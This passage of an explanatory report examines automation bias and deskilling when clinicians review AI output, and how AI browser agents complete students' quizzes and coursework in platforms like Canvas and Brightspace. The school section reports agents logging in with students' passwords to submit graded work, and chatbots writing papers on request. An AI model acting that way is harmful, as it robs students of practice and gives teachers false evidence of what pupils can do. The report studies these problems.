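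Training people about AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

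Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of those cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors averaged about 28 points.

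The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

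In all these experiments the researchers planted the errors and no patient was at risk. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of the randomised evidence on language models and diagnosis comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. Participants may be less careful with invented patients than with real ones, or more careful because researchers are watching and no other patients are waiting.

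Older evidence from practice is somewhat more encouraging. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity have long printed a suggested interpretation. In a study cited by *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, clinicians accepted about a quarter of wrong readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and rejected the rest. In 10 per cent of cases, the error led to unnecessary drug treatment. But a doctor can check this kind of reading within seconds, because the trace is on the same sheet of paper. A summary of a long medical history is much harder to verify, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

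*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in a trial with real patients. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell from physicians' notes which patients had used the chatbot. The classifier did little better than chance, and the notes for the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot. It doesn't show much about whether they would have caught a serious mistake, because the comparison didn't depend on the chatbot making one.

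Nobody has reported how many errors the people checking the AI missed in the LearnLM trial, the Massachusetts essay scoring or the Saudi gas plant. The medical figures are a reason to worry that teachers and plant operators miss errors too, but they can't be used to estimate how many. A teacher who knows the pupil or an operator who can read a second gauge can check the AI in ways the radiologists in the experiment couldn't.

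### Time and authority

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that high workload, difficult tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely. A physician with hundreds of approvals a day may have only seconds for each. Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages show how much time clinicians spend on this kind of review.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing an AI draft than writing the reply themselves. The evidence about time is fairly indirect because it comes from comparing the drafts with real replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* is consistent with this conclusion. In live pilots,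 clinicians made little use of the drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they sent. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

Some of the work of reviewing AI drafts is avoidable. At a large health system in New York City, the software drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80 per cent of the messages received no reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which analysed the records of 75 health professionals there, warns that the surplus drafts added to the burden of review. Reviewers who have to skim four unneeded drafts for every one they need are unlikely to read that one with full attention.

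Reviewers' authority is harder to measure than the time they have. Ofqual's external advisory group could see the problems with the 2020 grading algorithm but had no power to change how the regulator applied it. A hospital can check whether its reviewers have authority by asking how often one has halted the agent and what happened to that reviewer afterwards. If nobody has ever halted it, the agent may be excellent, or staff may have learned that stopping it causes more trouble than letting an error through.

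### Acting on the judgement

Reviewers can also give a machine's output too little weight, as Penda Health's clinicians often seem to have done with its red alerts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own readings.

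The radiologist and the software read the same image, so their readings are not independent. A shadow that looks like a tumour to the radiologist may well look like one to the software too. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

A hospital therefore can't solve the problem by telling its reviewers to be more sceptical. They would accept fewer bad recommendations but also reject more good ones. Reviewers need to know when the agent is likely to be wrong, and general warnings about AI don't give them that information.

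### Whether reliance erodes skill

A reviewer who can judge the agent's output today may be worse at it after a few years of relying on the agent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, drawing largely on industrial process control. Engineers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The operator needs more skill to take over than to run the process routinely, because something unusual has gone wrong, but now gets less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

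The most discussed recent evidence of deskilling comes from a study of four colonoscopy centres in Poland, which Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software to detect adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether it was done with the software. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it.

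The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction of AI and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

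The study was observational, and Zhou lists several reasons for caution. The patients examined before and after may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they may simply have hurried. There were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. The average number of advanced adenomas found, the kind that matter most, barely changed, but these were rare enough that the study could easily have missed a difference.

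Women made up 62 per cent of patients before the introduction and 55 per cent afterwards. Men were more likely to have an adenoma found, so this shift should have raised the detection rate, which makes the decline more convincing. Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that the decline was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, and they took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But this pattern makes the result less convincing, because chance would also produce it. A centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

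A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the hospitals removed it. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

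| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same, which looks much like ordinary variation.

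The doctors in the Polish study were still using the software in their other examinations, whereas those in the Norwegian study had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Temporary deskilling would fit a change in attention better than a loss of knowledge. A doctor with decades of experience is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, but could easily get used to software pointing it out.

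A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), complicates that explanation. A single hospital put the software in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years, so researchers could measure detection without the software while it was in use in the other rooms. Detection without the software did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve naturally over three years, which could hide a decline.

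The findings may also overlap more than they appear to. The confidence interval for the odds of detection after exposure to AI runs from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher for the experienced Norwegian doctors, and from 11 to 47 per cent lower for the Polish doctors. A modest loss would be consistent with both intervals, though the two studies counted different kinds of polyp. Hospitals have good reason to monitor their doctors' unassisted performance, but the evidence does not show that AI generally makes doctors worse.

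Doctors may also lose less skill in colonoscopy than in work where AI does more, because they still move the instrument, watch the screen and remove the polyp, while the software only points out possible polyps. A physician who reviews an agent's finished prescriptions no longer takes the history or chooses the drug, so more of the skill goes unused. A separate concern is that trainees may never acquire the skill.

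### When review adds errors

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told TechTarget that he learned to count blood cells under a microscope, which took 30 minutes to an hour and was error-prone. A machine now does it more accurately. Shah gives this as an example of good collaboration between people and machines, but it also supports an argument against requiring human review of everything a machine does. If a hospital made a doctor recount every sample by hand and used the doctor's count whenever the two differed, its blood counts would become less accurate.

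On some diagnostic tasks, language models may outperform physicians. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access missed most of the possible benefit. TechTarget describes an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 models outperformed physicians on all six reasoning tasks tested.

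*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own when the AI was the stronger of the two (*g* = −0.54), but the combination beat both when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46).

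Those experiments mostly predate today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis using only studies of generative AI. They found that people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The first figure is based on 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 results included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of what would happen in any particular clinic.

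A reviewer can do harm even while correcting most of the agent's mistakes. As in the escalation rule, *p* is the chance that the agent is wrong and *d* the chance that the reviewer corrects the error. If *s* is the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct decision, review reduces the number of errors only if

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *s*

The table shows 1,000 cases, with an invented reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of errors and spoils 4 per cent of correct decisions.

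| Agent's error rate | Errors without review | Corrected | Added | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 40 | 44 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but a better agent leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. With these figures, review does more harm than good once the agent is wrong in fewer than about 6 per cent of cases. In practice, the physicians who edited AMIE's diagnoses made more of them worse than better.

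The argument against review holds only if, among other conditions, the agent is better on the clinic's actual patients and not only on written cases. Thomas Buckley, a co-author of the o1 study, told TechTarget that the models were "still very far" from reproducing everything in a physician's reasoning, and cited physical examinations and medical images as examples of what remains hard for AI.

The comparison also assumes that the errors a reviewer adds are about as harmful as those the reviewer removes. In the 5 per cent row, the reviewer adds 38 errors and removes 30. If the removed errors are on average at least a third more harmful, patients are still better off with the review. This would be the case if the reviewer stops a fatal dose and occasionally orders an unnecessary blood test.

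A reviewer who is less accurate than the agent overall can still help by catching its mistakes and leaving the rest alone. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the software managed 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. If people and software had failed on the same pictures, choosing between their answers could not have beaten 81 per cent. In an experiment with the same design on detecting fake hotel reviews, the software alone scored 73 per cent, people alone scored 55 and the combination scored 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves.

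*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives mathematical conditions under which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The conditions depend on how the two's errors are correlated as well as on how accurate each is. Current models did not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting tasks, and prompts designed to make a model's errors complement a person's had limited effect. This supports the argument against review, but in forecasting both parties typically estimate the same number. A clinic can give its reviewer information that the agent lacks, such as the patient's full record, which makes the two more likely to fail on different cases.

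The argument therefore works well for blood counts, where the machine is accurate and the person has nothing to add, but is much weaker for prescriptions, where the reviewer may know something the agent doesn't. A clinic can find out which situation it is in by testing the agent alone, the clinician alone and the two together on the same cases. Most experiments don't test the agent alone, and neither do most pilots that report only an agreement rate.

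### Remedies and their evidence

A randomised trial supports giving reviewers a signal of which cases to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colour-coded traffic light with an accuracy rating produced by three language models from different families. Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

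That is about half the loss in the Pakistani trial, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and physicians. The traffic light also depends on the other three models detecting the error. They may detect a planted error more easily than one that all four models are prone to make, and a green light on a wrong answer could make the physician less careful than no light at all.

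Reviewers can be asked to judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Miura and colleagues argue that fluent drafts lead clinicians to passively verify a judgement instead of forming one, and judging first prevents this. But a reviewer can still abandon a good answer afterwards. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians attempted the same cases repeatedly, apparently first seeing the model's output on the second attempt. When that output was misleading, their answers often stayed the same or got worse. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 6 to nearly 5,900, so the study can show the direction of the effect but not its size.

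Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the agent's answer give up most of the time the agent was meant to save. A clinic could still have physicians decide a sample of cases this way, such as 5 per cent. It would then learn how often their independent judgments differ from the agent's, which an ordinary approval log cannot show.

Evidence that AI explanations help reviewers is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 update people gained more from AI that explained its answers. In the study of rare blood diseases, showing physicians the model's reasoning at the third attempt did not reduce the effect of its misleading answers. These results are compatible. Most advice in experiments is correct, so an explanation that makes people trust the advice more will raise their average score without helping them catch the wrong answers.

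A clinic can measure *d*, the share of errors a reviewer catches, directly by planting known mistakes in the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. A block must prevent the planted mistakes from reaching a patient. The clinic needs to plant a fair number of them to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 21 of 30, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 52 to 83 per cent, and if they catch 70 of 100, it narrows to between 60 and 78 per cent. The experiments on mammograms and diagnosis show that this method can expose weak review, but they did not test whether regular planting makes reviewers more careful. The clinic should plant omissions as well as wrong drugs and doses, because omissions are harder to catch.

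The case for limiting the number of reviews rests on the link between workload and automation bias, not on trials showing that a particular cap reduces errors. A limit also creates a backlog unless the agent takes fewer cases. Removing useless work is a better first step. If the New York health system could have reliably identified in advance which messages needed a reply, drafting only those replies would have cut the number of drafts by four-fifths without affecting patients.

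A second reader helps to the extent that they catch errors the first reader misses. Two independent readers who each miss 30 per cent of errors would together miss 9 per cent. If both rely on the same incomplete summary, they will miss many of the same errors, and a second reader who sees that a colleague has approved the case may hardly check it. The second reader should work without seeing the first verdict and, where possible, from the original record. This doubles the work, so it makes most sense for drugs such as blood thinners, where a single missed error can kill.

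The colonoscopy studies offer mixed evidence that regular unaided practice prevents deskilling. Doctors at the hospital that equipped only half its rooms with AI kept up their detection rate. The Polish centres also continued to perform some colonoscopies without AI, but if the decline there was real, this practice did not prevent it. A clinic that schedules unaided sessions should therefore measure performance in them. Routine manual running would not be enough for Bainbridge's operators, who must take over when something unusual fails, so they would also need to practise with simulated faults.

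Dividing the task between people and AI may help more than any of these improvements to review. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better, relative both to people alone and to the better of the two, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. A clinic could try it by having the agent collect the records and check for drug interactions while a pharmacist calls the patient to ask about new symptoms and diagnoses. The pharmacist would then add information the agent doesn't have, instead of checking its conclusions for errors.

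## When students and teachers delegate schoolwork

A patient who receives the right tablets benefits whether a doctor or an agent approved them. Schoolwork is different, because a teacher who sets twenty fraction problems has no use for the answers. The argument against letting an agent do them has three steps:

1. A school sets an assignment so that the learner practises a skill and the teacher finds out what the learner can do.
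2. The learner gets the practice only by doing the work, and the teacher can judge the learner only from work that the learner did.
3. An agent that does the work therefore defeats both purposes, even if every answer is correct.

Approval gates and sample checks are meant to catch wrong outputs, so they don't help when a student hands in correct work done by an agent. More capable agents make this problem worse because they make fewer of the mistakes that might have made a teacher suspicious.

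### Which steps belong to the learner

The clearest case is a browser agent that takes a graded quiz for a student. The student practises nothing, and the teacher sees full marks and moves on to the next topic. With a practice quiz, nobody gets an unfair grade, but the rest of the harm is the same. McMaster University's *Agentic AI*, a guidance page for instructors, warns that practice scores may stop matching students' readiness for the assessments that count. Students may discover that they are unprepared only in the final exam, when it is too late to catch up.

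An agent that only finds readings is harder to classify, because its effect depends on what the assignment is meant to teach. If a history teacher wants to see how well pupils argue about the causes of a war, the agent does roughly what a librarian would do. In a course on research methods, however, the agent does the searching that students are meant to practise. An agent that also summarises the readings takes over the reading too, which matters in both courses.

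Suppose a student who cannot use a mouse tells an agent which answer to select on a quiz. The student has still done all the thinking, so the quiz serves both purposes. If the same student tells the agent to answer the quiz, it serves neither. The learning platform may record similar clicks in both cases, so a ban on all agents would shut out a student who is doing the work. The purpose of the test matters too. Software that reads questions aloud to a student with dyslexia is harmless in a history quiz but not in a test of reading. A school therefore has to agree with the student which steps the software may take, and for which assignments.

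When a teacher uses an agent to write feedback, pupils don't lose any practice, because they still do the assignment themselves. The LearnLM trial suggests that good feedback can help a pupil whoever drafted it. But assignments are also meant to show the teacher what a pupil can do, and a teacher who no longer reads the work loses that information.

An assignment can be worth giving even if an AI can complete it. Children still need to learn addition, although calculators can add, so that they notice when a result is absurd. Some educators argue that an assignment an AI can complete was a poor one to begin with. One professor quoted in Anthropic's 2025 report on university teachers says the worry in such cases is whether educators are doing their job, rather than whether students are cheating. This criticism is fair when the assignment is busywork.

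In 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework*, the literary scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum attributes students' use of such agents to the transactional model that universities have adopted, in which students pay tuition and receive a credential. A student who sees a degree this way loses little by delegating the coursework. But the credential is valuable only while employers believe it reflects the holder's own abilities. Each student who delegates saves a little time but makes the degree slightly less informative for everyone else.

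### What agents can do inside a learning platform

Universities run their courses on learning management systems, websites that hold the lectures, quizzes, discussions and grades. The main ones include Blackboard, Brightspace and Instructure's Canvas. An AI browser such as Perplexity's Comet has a built-in assistant that can read whatever page the student has open. The student logs in, the assistant reads the questions and chooses answers, and the browser submits them through the student's account.

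Norman (2025), in *Perplexity Comet and online quizzes*, describes logging in to Brightspace with Comet, opening a quiz and asking the assistant, "what are the answers?" Staff at the Charleston School of Business (2025) found that Comet could complete and submit an unprotected quiz in seconds. By November 2025, California community college teachers were reporting agents that logged in with students' passwords and completed quizzes, discussions and assignments (California Virtual Campus, *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI*, 2025).

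Agents can now do most of a student's work in a course. *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students*, a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in August 2026, describes agents that watch lecture videos, take tests, write papers and discuss the reading with classmates. The quality of the work is less of an obstacle than it was. Spitalniak (2026) reports in *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says* that a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) concluded that month that AI can complete almost all of the written assignments the university gives undergraduates.

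None of this shows how many students use agents this way. The instructors in the Times report mostly inferred agent use from the work students handed in. Kathryn Kysar, who teaches at a community college, saw students fail an initial punctuation test and soon afterwards hand in essays full of correct semicolons. She may well be right about those students, but instructors can't use this method to count students whose agents wrote less suspicious essays.

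Agents also vary in reliability. In February 2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three of them on online surveys, which are simpler than coursework. Out of 30 attempts each at the basic version, Perplexity's agent completed 21, Claude 17 and Gemini none.

The most notorious product was Einstein, which the start-up Companion.AI launched that same month. The company claimed that Einstein would log in to Canvas every day, watch the lectures, write the papers and submit the homework while the student slept. Futurism's *New AI Agent Logs Directly Into College Platform Canvas* could not verify the claims. The founder, Advait Paliwal, answered critics by saying that education would have to adapt to AI as it had to calculators. The website soon came down, apparently over a trademark rather than cheating. In Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns*,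 Paliwal said he had received a cease-and-desist order from the firm that licenses Albert Einstein's name. A competitor could offer the same service under a different name.

### How agent makers and platforms responded

Perplexity made Comet free for students in September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that within weeks the company's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, warned students not to let Comet do all their work, after a developer posted a 16-second clip of it completing a whole assignment on the course site Coursera. Perplexity's marketing may have encouraged this use. Plagiarism Today's *Perplexity Drops the Academic Integrity Mask* (2025) reproduces screenshots, shared by an Australian academic, of an advertisement in which Comet writes an assignment while a student mixes a drink. Plagiarism Today could not find the original video.

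In late summer 2025, Google's Chrome browser began to show a "Homework Help" button when students opened Canvas courses. After universities and education companies protested, Google switched the feature off by default, according to the University of Missouri System's *Information and guidance on Chrome Homework Help*. But Google's chatbot, Gemini, did not refuse when the Times asked it to write a paper on a student's behalf, and neither did ChatGPT or Grammarly.

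Platform makers say they cannot solve the problem alone. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) states that no learning platform can reliably detect or block an agent, because the agent works through the student's account. Blackboard wants agent makers to sign every request their software sends with a secret key and publish a matching public key, which the platform would use to confirm where the request came from. A university could then see that an agent had submitted a quiz and apply its own policy, which might allow the disabled student's assistant and forbid other agents.

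OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the company's cloud browser already signs its requests under the same standard, so that websites can recognise them and let them through. A learning platform could presumably use the signature to block them instead. But this identifies only agents whose makers cooperate, and a missing signature does not prove that a person clicked. If the large companies signed their agents' requests and a small one didn't, students who wanted to cheat could use the small company's agent.

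Perplexity objects that forcing agents to identify themselves would endanger students' privacy and security. The objection has some merit, because a label on every click could reveal that a student relies on assistive software. But the university could handle that information as it handles other disability records, and the objection is weaker for students who don't need such software.

Instructure's customers have asked for more than signatures. Foothill College, in California, drafted a request for Canvas to detect and block automated activity. A user who made a similar request in *[Account Settings] Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas* complained that Instructure had marked an earlier one "Will Not Consider". Instructure staff have argued that blocking each new agent leads to an arms race, and that better assignments are a better defence. They are probably right about the arms race,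 but teachers, not Instructure, would have to redesign the assignments.

### Controls and what they achieve

Universities can use technical controls, rules and changes in assessment. The main technical control is a lockdown browser, which stops the student from opening other software during a test. The University of Missouri System's *AI testing threats and countermeasures* rates lockdown browsers as defeating agents both in a classroom and at home, and gives paper tests in a classroom the same rating. It rates unsupervised Canvas tests taken at home as vulnerable to every threat it considers. These ratings are the university's own judgement, not the results of a trial. Even the better arrangements only make it difficult to use smart glasses, which can feed answers to a student whose computer is fully locked.

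| Control | Kind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown browser | Technical | Doesn't cover a second device or smart glasses |
| Signed requests | Technical | Works only if agent makers cooperate |
| Typing patterns | Technical | A student can retype an AI's answer |
| Ban in the course policy | Rule | Hard to prove a breach |
| Exam in person | Assessment | Harder for students who work or live far away |
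| Personal or local questions | Assessment | An agent can invent a personal answer |

Blackboard has bought an app that learns how a student types, according to the Times report. Typing patterns could expose an agent that pastes in an essay, but they reveal much less in a multiple-choice quiz.

Enforcing rules depends on evidence, which is usually weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents wrote 50 of 500 essays, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of those but also flags 2 per cent of honest work. It would flag 40 essays by agents and 9 by students, so 9 of the 49 accusations would be false. A university can't expel students on that basis. Instructors told the Times that students often deny everything and that administrators seldom discipline them, partly because detection software makes mistakes.

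Rules addressed to the agent instead of the student may have some effect. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, the researchers repeated their test with "instructional guidance" in the survey. Perplexity's agent then completed 7 of 30 attempts, down from 21, and Claude's completed none, down from 17. Similar guidance in a quiz might discourage some agents. But a student who needs the grade has more reason than a researcher to try another agent or rephrase the request.

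Teachers can change how they assess students without having to detect AI use. Kysar now requires in-person midterm and final exams in some classes, with a paper dictionary at the front of the room. These exams give the teacher reliable evidence of what students can do and give students a reason to practise. They also make online courses less flexible. More than half of American college students took at least one class online last year, many because they work or have children. Marina Aminy, who directs California Virtual Campus, suggests offering a classroom exam on several days.

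The City University of New York tried a simpler change in an online statistics course. Part of the grade came from a forum where students named the clearest and "muddiest" concept in each unit and explained why. Ruru Rusmin, an assistant dean, argues that students had little incentive to cheat because the course rewarded them for admitting confusion. Her argument is plausible for a small part of the grade, though an agent could easily write a post that sounds confused. Any redesign also goes out of date quickly. The MIT committee wants faculty to be able to change their courses without a year of review by several committees.

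### What unrestricted help does to learning

The best-known evidence that AI help can displace learning comes from a field experiment at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) describes how nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics with one of two AI tutors or with none. Both tutors used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

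According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions. The teacher first reviewed a topic on the board. Pupils then practised, some classes with a tutor on a laptop and others with only their books and notes. Finally, all pupils took an exam without any help, in which every problem closely resembled one they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, and independent graders marked them.

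The table converts the results to marks out of 100, after statistical adjustment for differences such as earlier grades.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with GPT Base did 48 per cent better in practice than the comparison group, which had no AI, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. The size of the harm is uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the exam loss runs from about 1 to 10 marks. Pupils with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better in practice but about the same as the comparison group in the exam. A teacher who saw only their practice marks would have overestimated how much they had learned.

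The pupils also misjudged their progress. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results.

Bastani and colleagues considered whether GPT Base, which answered only 51 per cent of the practice problems correctly, had simply taught pupils wrong methods. If so, pupils' exam results should have suffered most on problems whose practice version GPT Base tended to get wrong. The researchers found no clear link for errors of logic, by far the more common kind, and a weak one for arithmetic errors. Pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", which fits the researchers' main explanation that pupils relied on the tutor instead of thinking through the problems themselves.

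The experiment cannot show that withholding answers protected the GPT Tutor group, because the tutor also had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and so rarely misled students. The exam also came minutes after the practice, so it doesn't show whether the difference would have lasted until the end of term.

The model used in Turkey is now old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. It's not clear how that would change the result. Better explanations should help pupils who read them, but an assistant that is nearly always right is also more tempting to depend on. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, but the versions it discusses, 3.5 and 4, are no newer than the model used in Turkey.

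A more recent trial, by contrast, found that AI improved learning. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn an unfamiliar topic with or without AI. Those with access scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and the gain persisted a week later. The July version of the paper describes supervised sessions in which students also wrote an analytical essay, followed by tests without AI. The AI assistants were ordinary products with no special safeguards.

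The two results are compatible if AI helps students when it frees time for what they are being taught, but hinders them when it does that work for them. The undergraduates spent less time writing and more time looking for information, and the tests measured what they knew about the topic. The Turkish pupils needed to practise solving problems, but GPT Base solved the problems for them. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by a company that sells such tools, similarly concludes that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when they let students skip the struggle needed to learn.

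Students in both trials at least saw the problems and decided what to ask, while a student whose agent takes the quiz doesn't even read the questions. The loss could therefore be larger than the one in Turkey, although neither trial measured the effect of handing the work to an agent.

### What teachers delegate

Teachers use AI mostly to prepare for teaching. Anthropic analysed about 74,000 conversations that people with university email addresses had with its Claude chatbot in May and June 2025. Of these, 57 per cent concerned developing courses and materials, 13 per cent research and 7 per cent assessing students.

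Assessment was a small category, but Anthropic classed 48.9 per cent of those conversations as mainly automation, meaning that Claude did the task instead of working on it with the teacher. Only managing finances and fundraising had a higher share, at 65 per cent. The 22 Northeastern University professors whom Anthropic surveyed considered grading the task at which AI was least effective. The two groups were different people, so this doesn't show that anyone delegated work they thought the AI did badly. The conversations also don't show how much of Claude's marking reached the students. The data leave out schoolteachers and probably over-represent AI enthusiasts.

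Products are making this kind of delegation easier. Instructure's IgniteAI Agent can carry out several steps across Canvas from a single request. An Instructure press release lists creating rubrics (marking schemes), aligning content and reviewing discussions among the agent's tasks. The James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching* (2026) says professors can also delegate grading to it. Before switching the agent on, a university should find out whether it drafts marks or records them, because the teacher's role is quite different in the two cases.

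The obvious reason to delegate is to save time. Anthropic cites a Gallup survey in which teachers estimated that AI saved them an average of 5.9 hours a week across all uses, not just marking. In a hypothetical case, a teacher who spends ten minutes marking each of 120 essays needs 20 hours. If an agent drafts the marks and comments, and the teacher spends four minutes reading each essay and correcting the draft, the job takes eight hours. The teacher could save those eight hours too by releasing the drafts without reading them or the essays, but would then learn nothing about the class from the essays.

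Consistency is a good argument for letting software mark essays. A tired teacher may mark the last essay more harshly than the first, or mark a pupil who tries hard more generously. Software can apply the same rubric to every essay. But if it misreads the rubric, it can make the same mistake 120 times, and the Massachusetts scoring error shows how many essays a single fault can affect. A school can get some of the benefit at lower risk by having the teacher mark first and the agent flag marks that seem inconsistent.

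Pupils' trust is harder to measure. One Northeastern professor told Anthropic that students pay for a teacher's time, not a language model's, and that AI marking wasn't good enough when they tried it. A pupil who disagrees with a mark also needs someone to explain it, and a teacher who hasn't read the essay can't. But a pupil may prefer a useful comment from software the same evening to a tick from a teacher three weeks later. Practice work, where only the comment matters, is therefore the safer place to start using AI.

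If pupils delegate the writing and teachers the marking, an essay can pass from one agent to another without anyone reading it, and the gradebook would still look normal. Trials of teachers' tools could check for this by testing pupils without AI, as Bastani and colleagues did. Anthropic's planned pilot of *Claude for Teachers* in Detroit's public schools will study teachers' wellbeing and practice, which would not show whether their pupils learn more.

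### What official guidance reserves to the teacher

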